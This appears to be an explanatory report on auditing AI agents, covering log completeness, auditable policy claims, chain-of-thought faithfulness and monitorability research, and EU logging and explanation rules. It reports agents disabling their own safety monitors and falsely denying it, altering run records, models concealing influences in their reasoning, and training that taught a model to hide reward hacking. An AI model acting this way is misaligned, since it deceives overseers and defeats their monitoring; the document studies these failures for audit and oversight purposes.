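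Nian and colleagues' evidence about existing agents is less direct. An automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not test the projects' records, but Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible.

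One reported method can recover some information when logs are missing. It hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, which an auditor can later use to identify which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When every agent identifier was stripped out, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. An auditor can't use these signals to check whether an agent followed a policy.

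The four levels do not measure completeness. An agent that leaves out order 1107 can sign the rest of its log and reach the top level.

### A log the agent doesn't write

A *harness* is the software that runs a language model as an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit or invent a log entry in each of 28 runs. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of the false records, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

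Entries can also go missing without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, rejected replies were missing from 19 of 28 logs, with no sign of a gap.

Comparing the system's log with an outside log detects alterations more reliably than careful reading, because a program can check each log against the other and find omissions as well as inventions and rewrites. When Dai and colleagues gave language models records with one careful alteration each, the most reliable model recognised 49% of the altered records. Comparing the two logs under rules fixed in advance found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about inventions on 84 unaltered records.

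Asking the agent what it did is no substitute for a second log, which is independent only if the agent can't turn it off. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a coding agent had removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

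### What a claim must specify in advance

Suppose the shop tells its auditor that "a person approves every large refund". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask what it would take to check such a statement. They call a claim *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
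- the decision rule

Before accepting a job, a professional auditor asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues adapted this test, and the claim "our agent is safe" fails it without anyone needing to check the logs.

If the claim is that every action complied with a policy, the decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every action, and every action complied.
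- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the log of approvals must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

### One claim about external emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3.

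P-7 requires a *grant*, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

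The table shows five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person had approved the grant | This email complied, but the auditor still has to check the others |
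| C | The agent's chat interface shows that a user confirmed an email to a press address. The gateway delivered it, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and shows three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. There is no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email, because someone else may have used the account |

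The confirmation in state C doesn't satisfy P-7, because it comes from the agent's own interface and isn't tied to a grant. The user may still have wanted to send the email. In state D, the person may have approved a grant that disappeared with the log, so the auditor can't report a violation of P-7 but can report the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

### The same records must get the same verdict

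Zhao and colleagues also prove that some kinds of evidence can never support a claim. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their own log, but they don't invent any.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. The agent and its team can't alter or forge those records.
- If an independent log shows that a signed-in account approved something, the account's owner approved it.

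A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Imagine two worlds. In one, the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees a and b in either world. The proof takes four steps:

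1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with email c.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The argument applies to any two worlds that have the same records but differ in whether the claim is true. Zhao and colleagues use it to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent.

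One condition is that a record outside the agent's control must cover the actions being audited. Suppose the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any such record. These records would then be the same whether or not it took that action, so they could not show that it took no forbidden actions. The auditor needs evidence that rules out the extra action, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

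Independent records must also link each approval to the action's arguments, just as the encoded REF-7 requires an approval for the specific amount and order. An approval that only the agent recorded doesn't meet this condition.

People can still approve actions in groups. For example, a supervisor could approve ten refunds together if the approval lists each order and amount. Zhao and colleagues warn that making people approve actions one at a time may encourage them to click without thinking.

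The auditor has to check completeness separately from integrity. Signing the agent's log, chaining its entries and sending checkpoints to an outsider don't prove that the log is complete. If the agent sends an email but never logs it, the log is the same as if the email had not been sent, so it passes every check in either case.

These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, since the agent might have a way around the gateway. The assumption that agents don't invent actions is also doubtful, given the fabricated entries in the *Hearsay* tests. Dropping this assumption only adds possible worlds, so it would not make any claim easier to support, but it would weaken a contradiction that relies on the agent's own log to show who acted.

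#### Why one exception is enough

A single email that broke the policy disproves the claim that every email complied. To show such a violation in state C, the auditor needs only a complete log of grants and evidence that the agent sent that email. Records of other emails can be missing, because nothing in them could make this one comply.

Support is much harder to establish, because any email the auditor hasn't seen might lack a valid grant. An auditor who has matched 999 of 1,000 deliveries to valid grants still can't return "supported".

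### Two entries and three payments

Suppose the agent never logged order 1107. The shop claims that every refund the agent paid on 14 October complied with the approval clause of REF-7, version 3. The shop and its auditor agree in advance to use the agent's log, the payment processor's list of refunds and the approval system's log, and to apply the decision rule described above.

The agent's log passes verification and shows two refunds, of $60 and $85, neither of which needed approval. From this log alone, the auditor has to return "undecidable", because the log would look the same if the agent had issued a third refund without recording it.

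The processor's list shows three refunds, including $240 on order 1107. The verdict now depends on who paid the $240 refund and whether anyone had approved it. The table applies only if the agent can't pay refunds any other way than through this processor.

| What the auditor finds about the $240 refund | Verdict on the shop's claim |
|---|---|
| Only the agent can use the account that paid it, and the complete approval log has no approval | Contradicted |
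| Only the agent can use the account that paid it, but the approval log for that morning is missing | Undecidable |
| The agent and the support staff share the account, and the complete approval log has no approval | Undecidable |
| A member of staff paid it from a separate account | Supported, because the claim covers only the agent's refunds |
| Only the agent can use the account that paid it, and a supervisor had approved $240 on order 1107 | Supported, although the gap in the agent's log is still a fault |

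If the agent could also issue store credit, which doesn't pass through the processor, the auditor would need a record of those credits too before returning "supported". The shop can avoid the other undecidable verdicts by giving the agent its own payment account and backing up the approval log. It should also compare the agent's log with the processor's list every day, checking each for refunds missing from the other. A refund that appears only in the agent's log may be a failed payment that the agent recorded as successful.

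The processor's list shows the missing payment but not the agent's reason for it, because the processor never received the reason. The shop could set its gateway to require a reason with every refund request and log it before forwarding the request. The gateway's log would then contain "within the window and below the approval limit" even if the agent's own log had no entry for order 1107.

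## Whether the stated reason is what caused the action

The gateway's log can prove that the agent wrote "within the window and below the approval limit" before it paid, but not that it paid for that reason.

Suppose the refund on order 1107 had been $150, and the order lookup had also returned a note from the sales team that read "valued customer". The agent pays the refund and writes its usual sentence. Both claims in the sentence are true and the payment meets every condition of REF-7, so the refund passes every check described so far. But if the agent would have encouraged a customer without the note to take a replacement instead, then the note helped cause the refund, and the sentence omits it.

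Finding this out matters to the shop because REF-7 entitles anyone to a refund within 30 days, so steering other customers away would break the policy in cases where there is no payment to check. The cause of the original $240 refund also determines how to fix the problem. The shop can correct the number if the agent had the wrong limit, but that may have no effect if the note led the agent to disregard the limit.

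### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and the most common test of its faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
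4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the hint had an influence.

Turpin and colleagues established this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the correct answers in a pattern, and models followed these cues on a set of hard reasoning tasks without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed rationale isn't necessarily more faithful.

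*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The gap between 39% and 59% for the same model suggests that the rate depends heavily on which cues a researcher picks.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six types of hint, 41,832 runs in total. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The admission rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The average rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest what the user would like to hear.

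These percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also vary with the type of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though the answers may also be shorter and less detailed. In either case, an organisation whose decision records keep the one-sentence reason but not the longer reasoning will lose many of these acknowledgments.

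### A note that arrives through a tool

In most of these tests the hint is in the user's message, whereas the "valued customer" note would reach the agent in a tool's reply. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured how much the location matters. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave 15 open-weight models a cue about the user's preference, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from emails, personal notes or browsing history.

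Let f be the share of answers that follow the preference, and v the share of those answers whose reasoning states a decision to follow it. The share that follows the preference without saying so is

u = f(1 − v)

If an agent favoured valued customers in 50 of 100 refunds and admitted it in 30 of those, then f = 0.5, v = 0.6 and u = 0.2.

All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the cue came through a tool; v differed by 0.08 to 0.77, and u was 0.03 to 0.21 higher. The models were also less open about preferences they had to infer, so a friendly email history would be even less likely than an explicit note to appear in the agent's reasoning.

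To narrow the gap between the two channels, Gema and colleagues told models to name everything that influenced them. The gap narrowed on seven models but widened on four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

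The exact values of u should be treated with some caution. Each scenario had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue, so some may have matched it by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. They also tested opinions, not payments.

### Changing the written reasoning

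Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model what share of a fictional population owns at least four TVs if 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the edit to get 6% and chose 4.67% from the available options, so the written steps had affected the answer.

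They made four kinds of change on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off partway | Whether the model had already settled on an answer | Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% on algebra problems |
| Add a mistake | Whether the model uses its own steps | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
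| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computing time alone improves answers | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword it | Whether the phrasing carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

The model relied on its reasoning most where reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without it. Checking that $150 is less than $200 is more like the easy science questions. A refund agent can probably decide without using anything it writes, so its text has less influence on the decision.

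Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still be accurate. The agent might decide to pay as soon as it sees that the amount is below the limit, then write that down as its reason. The stated reason would be true even though removing it wouldn't change the payment.

The opposite can happen as well. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test takes cases that a hint test has marked unfaithful and replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. If ŷ is the model's original answer to the hinted question and ŷ′ its answer with the dots, the score is

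F = 1 if ŷ′ ≠ ŷ, and 0 otherwise

A score of 1 means the model's answer depended on its reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, since nobody lists every influence on a decision. It is less helpful to the shop, because the note might lead the agent to write "a refund is the best outcome here", and that sentence might then lead it to pay. The text would score 1, but the shop still wouldn't know about the note.

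### Changing one fact about the order

The shop can run another kind of test without any access to the model's internals. A stated reason implies predictions about what the agent would do if the facts were different. In a copy of the system with the payment tool disconnected, the shop can change one fact at a time. For the $150 refund, "within the window and below the approval limit" implies the following:

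| Change | Behaviour the stated reason predicts | Behaviour that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "valued customer" note | Pays | Steers the customer to a replacement |
| Change the customer's name | Pays | Does anything else |
| Raise the amount to $210 | Asks a supervisor | Pays |
| Move delivery to 40 days ago | Declines, or seeks a goodwill exception | Pays as usual |

A language model may act differently each time, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the agent pays in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 6 of 20 without it. The note clearly matters, and if it never discourages a payment, it made the difference in about 12 of the 18, because about six would have happened anyway. The test doesn't identify which 12, so the shop knows roughly how the note affects payments in general but can't say for certain why the agent paid on order 1107.

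*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without adding hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different line of reasoning. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. The shop could ask its agent in one run whether order 1107 qualifies for a refund, and in another whether the refund should be refused. If the agent confidently answered yes both times, something other than the stated facts would have driven at least one answer.

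*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), citing Parcalabescu and Frank, notes that all these tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. An agent could pass every test in the table and still respond to something the shop never varied, such as the customer's postcode.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

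*Monitorability* is a looser standard than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Drawing on the institute's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

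One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could do this for problems that would take about six minutes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing reasoning with dots gave their model no benefit over answering immediately, so models then had little capacity for this kind of unwritten reasoning.

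The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of these two trends. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.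 draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction in the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning, which OpenAI took as good news. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control at its release, but nobody knew because the benchmark didn't exist yet. How much control matters is also unsettled. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the types of control and monitoring tested.

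For refunds, the growth in unwritten reasoning probably changes little, because the decision was always easy enough to make without writing anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) draws a more relevant distinction between monitoring what steps a model took and monitoring why it gave its answer. If the agent writes "22 is less than 30, and 150 is less than 200", the shop can see the steps. But the note is part of why the agent gave its answer, and the agent can write out every step without mentioning it.

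### When training rewards acceptable reasons

A company that checks its agent's rationales will be tempted to train the agent on the results, rewarding it when its reasons pass and penalising it when they fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) provides evidence from Google of what this can do. It describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly.

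Cheng quotes figures from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If 26% more signs means 26% more shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

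This was one small run, not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first one.

Suppose the shop's agent is rewarded in training for each completed refund whose stated reason passes the policy check. The agent can get more reward by deciding according to REF-7 or by writing reasons that look as if it had. If the check can't distinguish the two, both get the same reward. An agent that wrote "refunding because this is a valued customer" would fail the check and lose the reward. Training could remove the favouritism, but removing only the sentence would also be enough to pass the check.

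Keeping the longer reasoning out of the grading only partly solves this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several known pressures on written reasoning, including that the same model produces both the reasoning and the graded output. If training teaches the agent to omit the note from its official reason, it may also stop mentioning the note in its private working. The paper adds another pressure, a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted. According to Young, Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards during training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

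Accidentally exposing a model's reasoning to graders during training is common, but it doesn't always do visible damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case in which OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning of some recent models, and mentions that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not harmed monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Google's run may have turned out differently because its penalty targeted specific content, while a grader that merely sees the reasoning may give it little weight.

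Some training may even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity is *mutual information*:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the reasoning C. The method needs no monitor, so the model has none to learn to evade. It made reasoning more monitorable in three models after earlier training had degraded it, including one model that had learned to hide things from a monitor. But reasoning can predict an action without explaining it. For example, "I will refund the $150" removes all uncertainty about the payment but doesn't mention the note.

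The shop should therefore use its verifier to block bad refunds and find faults, but keep the verdicts on stated reasons out of training. A developer who rewrites the agent's instructions until 99% of its reasons pass may have selected for acceptable sentences, much as training on those verdicts would. Typed claims are safer to enforce because checking them doesn't depend on the agent's introspection.

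### Evidence from inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes and generates text. Interpretability researchers look in these numbers for evidence of what influenced an output, so that they don't have to rely on the model's explanation.

A *probe* is a small program that reads one concept from the activations. In its simplest form it computes

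p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. The shop could train a probe on refund cases with and without a "valued customer" note, then see whether it detects the concept as the agent decides on order 1107.

This would show that the information was present, but not that the agent used it. The agent read the note, so the probe might respond just as strongly when the note had no effect. A researcher can test for an effect with *activation patching*, which involves running the case with and without the note, copying some activations from the run without the note into the run with it, and checking whether the agent's decision changes. If the agent now suggests a replacement instead of paying, those activations carried the note's influence.

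*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues (2026) that used multiple-choice questions to train two probes on a model's activations, one to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the answer the model would choose. The two predictions could differ, meaning the model held information that its answer didn't reflect. When the researchers adjusted the activations to align the choice with the knowledge, the gap closed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* itself looks for a similar gap between a model's internal representation of whether a maths problem is solvable and what the model is about to say.

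Probes can also run before the model writes any reasoning. If a probe could already predict the payment at that point, the written reason would come too late to produce the decision, though it might still describe the decision correctly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses probes to look for such reasoning, which does not affect the answer.

None of these methods can yet certify that a stated reason caused the action. To certify the reason "within the window and below the approval limit", an examiner would have to show that those two facts caused the payment and that nothing else important did. A probe detects only the concept it was trained to find. If it was trained on clear examples, it may fail on unusual refunds, and the examiner has no record of true causes to check the probe against. Patching can show that one influence mattered, but when it finds no effect, the examiner may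 have changed the wrong activations, or the model may have carried the same information elsewhere.

A more basic obstacle is that a shop renting a model over the internet usually can't see its activations and would have to rely on the developer. Even developers have done little with activations for this purpose. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI is investing in other methods that look inside the model but doesn't yet use them for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

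### What an imperfect trace can still reveal

Many researchers accept all of this and still want to keep written reasoning and read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but say the same of every other known method of oversight. They recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety measures and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect whether it can be monitored. Young describes a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor only needs the reasoning to correlate with behaviour people care about, which is a weaker requirement than mirroring the model's computation.

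There is good evidence for the weaker claim. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that reading current models' reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, adds that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, even though GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is markedly harder to monitor overall.

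An admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose the note causes 300 of 1,000 refunds, and the agent admits this in its reasoning for 180 of them and never mentions the note otherwise. Each of the 180 admissions identifies a real problem. The note also caused 120 of the other 820 refunds, so the agent's silence lowers the probability that the note caused a refund from 30% to about 15%. Rereading those 820 traces won't lower it further. But the shop doesn't need to find all 300 cases to discover that its agent favours valued customers, because a handful of admissions would be enough to start an investigation.

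How much it helps to read an agent's reasoning depends on the kind of problem. Gema and colleagues had a language model read transcripts and judge whether the agent had tailored its answer to the user's preference. They measured how often the model ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it saw both the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning accounted for at most 0.019 of that score when the preference was in the user's message, and for no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitoring model gained slightly more from the reasoning, including on the tool cases. Favouring a customer takes no deliberate steps, whereas a plan to disable a monitor takes several that an agent may have to write out.

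Someone also has to notice an admission. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If the shop's monitor searches only for words like "bypass" or "fake", it will miss an admission like "she's a valued customer, so let's just refund her".

The shop can address this particular influence more simply by removing the note from what the order lookup returns. The agent needs the delivery date, the amount, the payment method and any approval, but the sales team's opinion has no role under REF-7. The agent might still infer the customer's value from a long order history, so the shop should hide the history too, then repeat the paired runs with new and long-standing customers to see whether a difference remains.

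## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Laws on automated decisions usually require less than the checks described so far. Some require a log of events, and others require an organisation to give its reasons to the person affected. None of the laws below requires the organisation to prove in each case that a stated reason caused the decision. American credit law comes closest, because it requires the stated reasons to be accurate.

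### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

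Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, or helping the deployer monitor its operation. The full wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but not the reasons for the system's actions. A credit-scoring system could probably comply by logging its inputs, outputs and errors, without recording why it refused anyone.

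A system's provider and its deployer must each keep the logs they control. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's, which lasts at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If a bank rents a scoring system over the internet, part of the log may exist only on the provider's servers. An applicant who complains after eight months may find that the bank and the provider have both lawfully deleted their logs.

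Article 14, on human oversight, does not require any records. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, "correctly interpret" its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An agent's written rationale might help them interpret the output, but it could also make them overconfident. Article 14 sets no test for such a rationale.

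### Application dates and the right to an explanation

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates:

| Provision | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
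| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 (logs and oversight) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 (explanation of individual decisions) | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

Article 86 keeps its original date, the general one set in the amended Article 113, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act already exists on paper, but it probably has little effect so far. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Also, under the amended Article 111(2), if a system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. This limit covers every Annex III system now in use. A court could still decide that Article 86 binds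 deployers today, because lawmakers did not change its date when they postponed the others, and Annex III already lists the uses it covers.

The exemption for older systems could last for years. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the amending regulation extends it to every unit of the same type and model, as long as one unit was lawfully on the market in time and the design stays the same. The recital gives no example of a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model with a newer one would count. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

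The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, not the provider, must give the explanation.

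Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to write the explanation at the time of the decision. A bank could write one after a complaint, whereas the American *Chenery* rule stops government agencies from relying on after-the-fact reasons in court. The article also doesn't require anyone to compare the explanation with the logs. A deployer that kept only the Article 12 events for a language-model agent might have to reconstruct the agent's reasons from its inputs and outputs.

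The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it will therefore remain secondary to the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A plausible justification that played no part in the assessment would not meet this requirement, but the person receiving it would have difficulty telling.

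### Two standards for AI logs

Article 12 doesn't specify which events to log or in what form. European standards are meant to do that. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard written for this purpose is *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent it to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. The free sample contains only the table of contents, the definitions and the opening of the requirements, so readers have to buy the draft to see the detailed rules on which events to log.

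No heading in the draft's table of contents concerns the reasons for a system's actions. The draft also gives traceability a limited purpose. Logs must support "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" so that an authority or provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A refund agent could meet that test while breaking its shop's approval limit, because the provider defines the intended purpose and the shop sets the limit.

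The draft's definition of an "event" would still be useful for checking policy because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A log designed around that definition could record that an approval never arrived, which an ordinary log of completed actions would miss.

The other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is international and more general. National bodies voted on the draft's European edition, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is listed as a final draft, but the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026.

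The free sample of the 2025 draft covers more. It allows a log to include inputs, outputs, errors and decisions, such as approving a transaction. A log can also include annotations that "provide interpretive context", and an agent's rationale would fit there. The logging component may be part of the AI system or external to it, so the draft allows but does not require an independent record. Developers must explain and justify their criteria for logging events, but the public clauses do not require reasons for the decisions recorded in the log.

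The sample stops before the clause on what to log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, lists the clause's contents as error details, the steps taken to handle errors, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, but does not include reasons. A company could store rationales under either standard, but nothing public suggests that it would have to, though the final texts may differ.

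### Duties to state reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act takes the opposite approach. Under Article 17, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to include:

- the restriction, with its territorial scope and duration where relevant
- the "facts and circumstances relied on" in the decision
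- any use of automated means
- the legal ground or contract term, and why the content falls under it
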